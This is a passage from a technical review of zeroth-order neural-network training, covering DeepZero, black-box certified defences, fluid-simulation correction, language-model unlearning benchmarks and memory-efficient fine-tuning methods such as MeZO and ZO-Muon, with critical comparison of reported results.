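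| Share of weights left out | Weights perturbed | Queries per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270,000 | 270,001 |
| 80% | 54,000 | 54,001 |
| 90% (the default) | 27,000 | 27,001 |
| 99% | 2,700 | 2,701 |

The paper's convergence bound suggests that pruning reduces the number of queries per step but may require proportionally more steps. After K steps with a fraction p of the weights left out, the bound depends on K(1 − p). Each step uses about (1 − p)d queries, so K(1 − p) is the total number of queries divided by d. For a fixed total, the bound is therefore the same at every level of sparsity. Pruning reduces the total number of queries only if networks train better with sparse updates than the bound guarantees.

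Two further techniques reduce the time per query. The first, feature reuse, stores the output of each layer. Changing a weight in layer 15 has no effect on layers 1 to 14, so the forward pass can start from the stored output of layer 14. This halved the training time, about what one would expect if the computation were spread evenly through the network and the average pass covered half of it. RGE can't reuse features this way because it changes every layer at once.

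The other technique, forward parallelization, divides the selected weights among several graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU measures the slopes for its own share, and adding the results gives the full estimate. Training speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs. The method does not change the batch size, whereas first-order training usually spreads work by splitting larger batches of data, which can reduce accuracy.

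### Accuracy and cost on CIFAR-10

DeepZero trained ResNet-20 to 86.94% accuracy, at the time the best published result for training without gradients. The same network reached about 92.7% when trained with ordinary gradients, even with a tenth of its weights removed, so DeepZero's network made nearly twice as many mistakes. Chen and colleagues state that DeepZero beat first-order training of a pruned network at sparsities between 90% and 99%. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which gives 88.55% accuracy for such a network at 90% sparsity.

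With batches of 512 images, an epoch took an hour on four V100 GPUs, so the standard 50 epochs would take about two days. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each epoch has 98 steps, and the full run would take roughly 130 million queries. First-order training would take one forward and backward pass per step, or 4,900 in all.

Chen and colleagues compared DeepZero with other ways of avoiding backpropagation. Pattern search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that help, did better than DeepZero with 100 training images but worse with every larger set, up to 32,000. Feedback alignment sends errors backwards through fixed random weights, and its direct version sends them straight to each layer. Align-ada is a related method designed for wide networks. The table shows results on an eight-layer network, and width is the number of channels per layer.

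| Method | Width | Accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZero | 32 | 57.7% | 4.34 |
| DeepZero | 64 | 64.1% | 28.15 |
| Feedback alignment | 64 | 46.5% | 0.36 |
| Feedback alignment | 512 | 45.4% | 3.79 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 64 | 49.9% | 0.42 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 512 | 54.1% | 3.52 |
| Align-ada | 64 | 49.9% | 0.48 |
| Align-ada | 512 | 58.0% | 4.59 |

DeepZero was much more accurate at the same width, but given about four and a half hours, it only tied with the widest Align-ada network. Its six-point lead took six times as long. Its practical advantage is that it can train a system with a black box inside it, which the alignment methods can't do because they need access to the network's internal operations.

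### Defending a classifier without seeing inside it

One such system is an image classifier whose owner won't reveal its weights but wants protection against adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues used DeepZero to train a defence based on randomized smoothing, which can guarantee that no small change to an image will change the classifier's output.

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, the answer is safe against any change of length less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and 97.7% of the votes, the safe radius is 0.5. In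 practice p is estimated from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so denoised smoothing puts a denoising network in front of the classifier. Training adjusts the denoiser until the classifier gives the same answer for the cleaned-up copy as for the original. Backpropagation would have to pass through the classifier to reach the denoiser. ZO-AE-DS, an earlier method from Liu's group without Livermore authors, used ZO estimates instead. It added an autoencoder, which compresses the image, to reduce the number of variables, but the compression lost detail that the classifier needed.

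DeepZero left out the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues first used ordinary gradients to train the denoiser to remove noise, which doesn't involve the classifier. According to ZO-GraSP, nearly all the weights worth adjusting were in the first and last layers, and they then fine-tuned only the last layer by querying the black-box classifier. The table gives certified accuracy on ten ImageNet classes, the percentage of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which it can guarantee the same answer under any perturbation up to the given radius. Both ZO methods used 1,152 queries per gradient estimate.

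| Radius | First-order training | ZO-AE-DS | DeepZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.33 | 63.60 | 86.02 |
| 0.25 | 81.67 | 52.80 | 76.61 |
| 0.5 | 68.87 | 43.13 | 61.80 |
| 0.75 | 49.80 | 32.73 | 43.05 |

DeepZero recovered most of the accuracy that ZO-AE-DS lost. But the denoiser was already trained, so the result is better evidence that DeepZero can fine-tune a network through a black box than that it can train one from scratch.

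### Correcting a fluid simulation

The other application returned to the problem in Diffenderfer's feasibility study. A solver for the equations of fluid flow divides space into a grid, and a coarse grid is quick to compute but inaccurate. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to correct a coarse simulation of fluid flowing past a rod, using a simulation with twice the resolution in each direction as the reference. If P is one step of the solver and C is the network, each new state is

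sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ) + C(P(sₜ)).

Each correction affects every later step, and training measured the error over 16 consecutive steps. DeepZero needs no derivatives of P because it only reruns the simulation with a slightly different network. At 95% sparsity, each update perturbed about 2,800 of the network's 56,898 weights. Each query ran 16 solver steps, so an update took about 45,000 solver steps for every starting state.

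On five test flows, the corrected simulation was more accurate than both the uncorrected one and a network trained on stored simulation data without the solver running. A network trained with first-order gradients through the solver was more accurate still. That comparison was possible because PhiFlow, the simulator in the test, supplies gradients, so the experiment only imitated a black-box code. The test flows fell within the range of turbulence covered by the training flows.

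### How far the method scales

Chen and colleagues write that their advances "are not intended to overcome the ultimate scalability challenges" of training networks of any size. They name the number of queries as the main limitation. At a given sparsity, doubling the number of weights doubles the queries per step. It usually also increases the computation per query, so the computation per step grows roughly with the square of the network's size. A network of 27 million weights, 100 times as large as ResNet-20, would need 2.7 million queries per step even with 90% of the weights left out.

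Later research has not removed this obstacle. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, a 2025 review, describes perturbing weights one by one as computationally heavy. *Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used DeepZero's architecture for its CIFAR-10 tests and reached 65.0% accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *An Educated Guess* (November 2026) used a six-layer network that backpropagation trains to 83.6% accuracy. In *Position* (2026), Liu, Lang and colleagues argue that ZO methods have more potential than most researchers assume, but they acknowledge that training from scratch is still mostly limited to small networks.

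## 2024 to 2026: unlearning in language models and the case for zeroth-order training

After DeepZero, the collaborators turned to large language models. Two papers from 2024 and 2025 cover machine unlearning, which removes chosen data or knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. Both use ordinary gradients rather than ZO optimization. A 2026 position paper defends ZO optimization as a way to train large models. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura are the Livermore authors of all three papers, and their co-authors come from Liu's group.

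### Unlearning with curvature

A developer may have to remove private data or a copyrighted book from a model, or may want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining without the material is the surest method, but it costs too much for a large language model. Developers instead fine-tune the model to minimize

ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r).

The forget set D_f contains the material the model should unlearn, and the retain set D_r contains unrelated text. The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has unlearned that material, the retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model still performs well on other text, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

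Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, studied how the choice of optimizer affects the result. Their reason for using curvature came from influence unlearning, an older method that estimates in a single step where retraining would have ended. At the end of training, the gradients from the two sets of data cancel, so g_f + g_r = 0. Taking away the forget set leaves the gradient g_r = −g_f, and the weights are no longer at a minimum. Newton's method would then move them by −H⁻¹g_r, which gives

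θ_new = θ + H⁻¹g_f.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Dividing by the curvature lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in sharply curved ones. In the earlier example, f = x² + 3y² at (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 6) and the second derivatives are 2 and 6. The Newton step is therefore (1, 1), which reaches the minimum at (0, 0) in one step. Ordinary gradient descent could not do this with any learning rate.

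A language model's loss is not a simple bowl, so one step is inaccurate, and nobody can invert H for billions of weights. SOUL takes many small steps instead. It uses Sophia, an optimizer that estimates only the diagonal of H, and moves each weight by

η · clip(m / max(γh, ε), 1).

Here m is a running average of the gradient, h is a running estimate of the curvature, γ and ε are constants, and the clip limits how far any one weight moves. SOUL descends on the retain set and, with some loss functions, ascends on the forget set.

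The main test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. Jia and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned the authors' profiles and made it forget a tenth of them, the forget set. They tried three loss functions. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set, preference optimization trains it to give answers such as "I don't know", and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered about 85% of the questions on each set.

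| Loss function | Forget set, first-order | Forget set, SOUL | Retain set, first-order | Retain set, SOUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 72.75% | 10.25% | 76.50% | 72.25% |
| Preference optimization | 37.00% | 28.75% | 82.75% | 82.75% |
| NPO | 16.00% | 16.00% | 80.75% | 81.25% |

SOUL helped most with the weakest loss function. It made no difference to NPO's accuracy on the forget set, but it made the forgotten text harder to recognize as training data. A detector's score, for which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.79 in the original model to 0.31 with first-order NPO and 0.23 with SOUL. Jia and colleagues counted lower scores as better, but a score far below chance means the forgotten text looks unusually unfamiliar, which could reveal that someone removed it.

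In a second test, the model had to stop reproducing the Harry Potter books. With gradient difference, first-order unlearning reduced a measure of overlap with the original text from 3.50 to 0.63, and SOUL reduced it to 0.42. SOUL was also more robust than first-order methods to one set of jailbreak prompts, which try to draw out the forgotten material. Jia and colleagues listed the lack of wider robustness tests and the size of their models as limitations.

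### How little of the forget set is needed

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the data instead of the optimizer in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. They found that a random 5% of the forget set was enough for unlearning on two standard benchmarks, WMDP and MUSE. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, and MUSE tests whether a model still remembers news articles and the Harry Potter books.

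The table shows results on WMDP for Zephyr-7B, an open language model. RMU is a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set. Random guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam on which the original model scored 58.5%.

| Subject and method | Hazardous questions: before | Full forget set | Random 5% | General knowledge: full set | Random 5% |
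|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.7% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Biology, NPO | 64.7% | 25.9% | 27.5% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 44.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 44.5% | 31.8% | 32.8% | 56.8% | 57.2% |

A smaller forget set needs more passes. RMU normally goes through the full set once, but with 1% of the biology set it needed more than 70 passes to match that result. Seventy passes through 1% of the text process as much text as 0.7 of a full pass, so the method saves data but little computation. Choosing the subset by three more elaborate methods instead of at random gave gains that mostly fell within the variation between random draws.

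To explain the effect, Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in each subset most relevant to the hazardous topic, then ran unlearning on those words alone. This achieved most, but not all, of the effect. They suggest that the documents in the forget sets overlap heavily, so a small number of important words drive the unlearning.

If so, the benchmarks are easier to pass than they appear. A model may score low on the hazardous questions only because certain words make it break down, and its answers to such prompts were indeed gibberish. Much of the knowledge also survived. Adversarial prompts raised accuracy on the biology questions from 30.5% to 52.3% after unlearning with the full set, and from 28.0% to 48.7% after unlearning with 5% of it. Fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics problems or news articles also restored some of the knowledge, sometimes faster in the models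 that had unlearned from a small subset. The small subset therefore matches the full set on the benchmark score, but its unlearning does not always last as long. Pal and colleagues want future benchmarks to account for the size of the forget set.

### Fine-tuning with forward passes

Interest in ZO training of language models grew after Malladi and colleagues published MeZO in 2023. Backpropagation stores the gradient and the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also stores running averages for every weight. MeZO avoids this storage by making two forward passes, at θ + μu and θ − μu, and updating the weights along the single random direction u. Storing u would take as much memory as the weights, so MeZO keeps only the random-number generator's seed and regenerates u when needed.

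According to *OAT-Rephrase* (2025), MeZO came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks using a twelfth of the memory. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* that MeZO could fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights on one 80-gigabyte GPU, while fine-tuning with gradients takes eight.

Zeroth-order training may be feasible for models with billions of weights despite the variance of RGE. *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the fine-tuning loss curves appreciably in relatively few directions. The number of steps can then depend on those directions instead of on the total number of weights.

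In 2024 OPTML and co-authors at IBM and several universities, but none at Livermore, published a benchmark of ZO methods for fine-tuning. They drew attention to task alignment, which means wording a task to resemble pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, the model might complete "It was" with "great" or "terrible". ZO fine-tuning depends heavily on this alignment, whereas first-order fine-tuning works without it.

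### Six positions on zeroth-order training

In the position paper, which appeared at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Liu and colleagues argue that ZO optimization is "underexplored, not underpowered". They take six positions:

1. The choice of random directions matters because it controls the variance of the estimate.
2. Researchers should weigh any reduction in variance against the queries it costs, and look for methods whose query cost grows more slowly than the number of variables.
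3. They should compare ZO methods with forward gradients, which compute the slope u·∇f exactly instead of from a difference. If a forward gradient succeeds where a ZO method fails, the problem lies in the method and not in the task.
4. ZO methods should search a small subspace of the weights instead of the full space.
5. Developers should exploit the simplicity of forward passes when they spread training over many machines.
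6. Researchers should test ZO methods both with and without task alignment.

To support the first three, Liu and colleagues reviewed ten papers from recent ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR conferences. Nine dealt with the choice of directions. Only one fully examined the tradeoff between variance and queries, another did so in part, and none made a forward-gradient comparison. Liu and colleagues chose this small sample themselves, but it supports the "underexplored" half of their claim. It doesn't show how well ZO methods would perform if researchers followed the advice.

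In the paper's own experiment on task alignment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with MeZO and three later ZO methods on three language tasks. Most of the methods were much less accurate without alignment, and their ranking changed. This is a good reason to distrust published rankings, but it also suggests that some of the success of ZO fine-tuning comes from making the task easier.

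The argument for ZO training across many machines is that they need to send each other little data. A gradient for 8 billion weights is 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a ZO worker can send one measured slope and a random seed, which the others use to rebuild the direction. ZO training also needs no backward pass, so machines that each hold part of the network spend less time waiting, and developers can use software built for running models quickly. However, the messages are small because each contains only one slope, so the communication saved per step may be lost if training needs many more steps.

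### Estimating the gradient in a subspace

Let P be a matrix with d rows and r columns, where r is much smaller than d and the columns are perpendicular and of length 1. The subspace estimate is

ĝ = [ (f(θ + μPu) − f(θ)) / μ ] Pu,

where u now has only r random entries, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Putting Pu in place of u in the derivation for ordinary RGE gives

ĝ ≈ P(uuᵀ)Pᵀ∇f.

These estimates average to PPᵀ∇f, the projection of the gradient onto the subspace. Their total variance is (r + 1)‖Pᵀ∇f‖², compared with (d + 1)‖∇f‖² for ordinary RGE with normally distributed directions. With a million variables and r = 64, the multiplier falls from about a million to 65.

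However, the estimate misses any part of the gradient outside the subspace. In the example f = x² + 3y², where the gradient is (2, 6), searching only along y gives (0, 6.03), which is 2.00 away from the gradient. Searching only along x gives (2.01, 0), which is 6.00 away and hardly better than using a single random direction.

Liu and colleagues expect the loss to be small because gradients in deep networks often have low rank, with most of the gradient lying in a few directions. But they suggest choosing P at random, and a random subspace captures on average only r/d of the gradient's squared length. If f curves equally in all directions, the best average improvement from one estimate is proportional to ‖Pᵀ∇f‖²/(r + 2). For a random subspace this is about ‖∇f‖²/d, almost the same as for ordinary RGE, so lower variance alone brings no gain. To do better, the method needs a subspace that captures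 more than r/d of the gradient's squared length, uneven curvature that it can exploit, or some further use of the cleaner estimate.

### A test of the subspace argument

Lang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried one such use in *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization*. The paper comes from OPTML, with co-authors at the University of Minnesota, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Alibaba, but none at Livermore. Their method, ZO-Muon, adapts Muon, a first-order optimizer that treats each layer's gradient as a matrix. Any matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the strengths of its separate patterns. Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, which gives every pattern the same strength so that none dominates the update.

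Applying this step directly to ordinary ZO estimates did worse than MeZO, probably because it also amplified the noise. ZO-Muon instead estimates the gradient in a random subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions per weight matrix, equalizes the patterns there, and converts the result back to the full space. It averages several directions per update, typically four for language models, because with only one direction, equalizing would keep the sign of the measured slope but discard its size.

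The table compares ZO-Muon with MeZO and with MeZO using the subspace estimate alone. LoRA is a first-order method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The scores are averages over six language tasks. Time and total GPU memory are for Llama3-8B on one of these tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

| Method | Llama3-8B | OPT-13B | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
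| Full first-order fine-tuning | 88.3 | 85.0 | 22 min | 131 GB on 4 GPUs |
| LoRA | 82.6 | 79.2 | 14 min | 56 GB on 2 GPUs |
| MeZO | 76.3 | 71.8 | 4 h 52 min | 21.0 GB |
| MeZO with subspace estimate | 76.3 | 74.5 | 4 h 20 min | 19.2 GB |
| ZO-Muon | 80.2 | 76.0 | 3 h 57 min | 19.4 GB |

The subspace estimate alone improved the average for OPT-13B but not for Llama3-8B, where it did better on two tasks and worse on three. Equalizing the patterns improved both averages. A subspace that Lang and colleagues built from earlier ZO gradients did no better than a random one. Their results support the combined method more than they support the variance argument.

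ZO-Muon still trailed full fine-tuning by eight or nine points. It took 17 times as long as LoRA but used about a third of the memory. Its gap with first-order training was wider in image classification. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a large vision model reached 72.4% with ZO-Muon, 47.3% with MeZO and 91.7% with first-order training.

### Opposing views and other evidence

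Liu and colleagues answer three opposing views, including some researchers' view that ZO optimization is already powerful enough, given its success with adversarial examples and its convergence proofs. They reply that images have far fewer variables than networks have weights, and that the proofs largely leave out limits on queries, memory or time.

Others believe that variance makes the method fundamentally unsuitable for large models. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to searching the full space and ignoring the practical advantages of forward passes. Existing theory is consistent with both views. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that dependence on the number of variables is unavoidable without further assumptions, and others that replace this number with a measure of the loss's total curvature. Whether the method suits large models therefore depends on how much structure real losses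 have. Fine-tuning appears to have enough for ZO methods to work, but there is much less evidence that they work for training large networks from scratch.

The third view holds that progress depends mainly on better gradient estimators, whereas Liu and colleagues want equal attention to how the computation runs. Recent results support both positions. In *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that generating perturbations and updating weights took about 46% of the time in a MeZO step on a model with 6.7 billion weights. They made training 1.7 to 3.0 times faster by perturbing only the layers that seemed to matter most.

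Better estimators have also helped. In *FZOO*, Dang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported that MeZO took about 20 times as long as Adam on RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million weights. Their method takes larger steps where the loss varies little between random directions. It needed one-eighteenth as many forward passes as MeZO on that model, and one-third as many on average across all the models they tested. Its average accuracy on RoBERTa-large was 71.4%, compared with 67.4% for MeZO and 74.9% for full fine-tuning.

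Tan and colleagues' method, GRZO, uses a different direction for each training example instead of one for the whole batch. On Llama3-8B it averaged 78.6 over nine tasks, while MeZO averaged 75.6. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, GRZO scored 81.6% without using a subspace, about the same as ZO-Muon's 81.2%. Each step took 23% longer than MeZO's, and memory stayed within 0.5% of what a forward pass needs. One of GRZO's authors also worked on ZO-Muon, so the two results are not fully independent.

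The memory advantage looks smaller when compared with first-order methods that also save memory. Activation checkpointing stores the activations of only some layers and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. The number of layers stored typically falls from L to about √L, according to *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025), so a 36-layer model would keep about six. In *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, also presented at ICML 2026, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues note that most studies of ZO fine-tuning leave checkpointing out of the comparison. They included it and found that ZO methods reduce activation memory but need more computation and take longer to converge.

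*ZOIF* (2026) reports memory use for a related task, estimating how much each training example influences a model with about a billion weights. The first-order method used 3.91 gigabytes, compared with 2.96 for the ZO method. Checkpointing and moving activations off the GPU reduced the first-order method's memory use to 3.18 gigabytes, 7.4% more than the ZO method's, but nearly tripled its running time.

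Besides saving memory, ZO training may steer models towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights do little harm. The blurred function that RGE follows is approximately f + (μ²/2)·tr(H), where tr(H), the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, measures total curvature. Zhang and colleagues proved that the extra term has this effect for convex functions, and they saw the curvature fall when they fine-tuned RoBERTa. *More Than Memory Savings* links this flatness to continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another. With ZO training, the model forgot less of the earlier tasks but learned the new ones more slowly.
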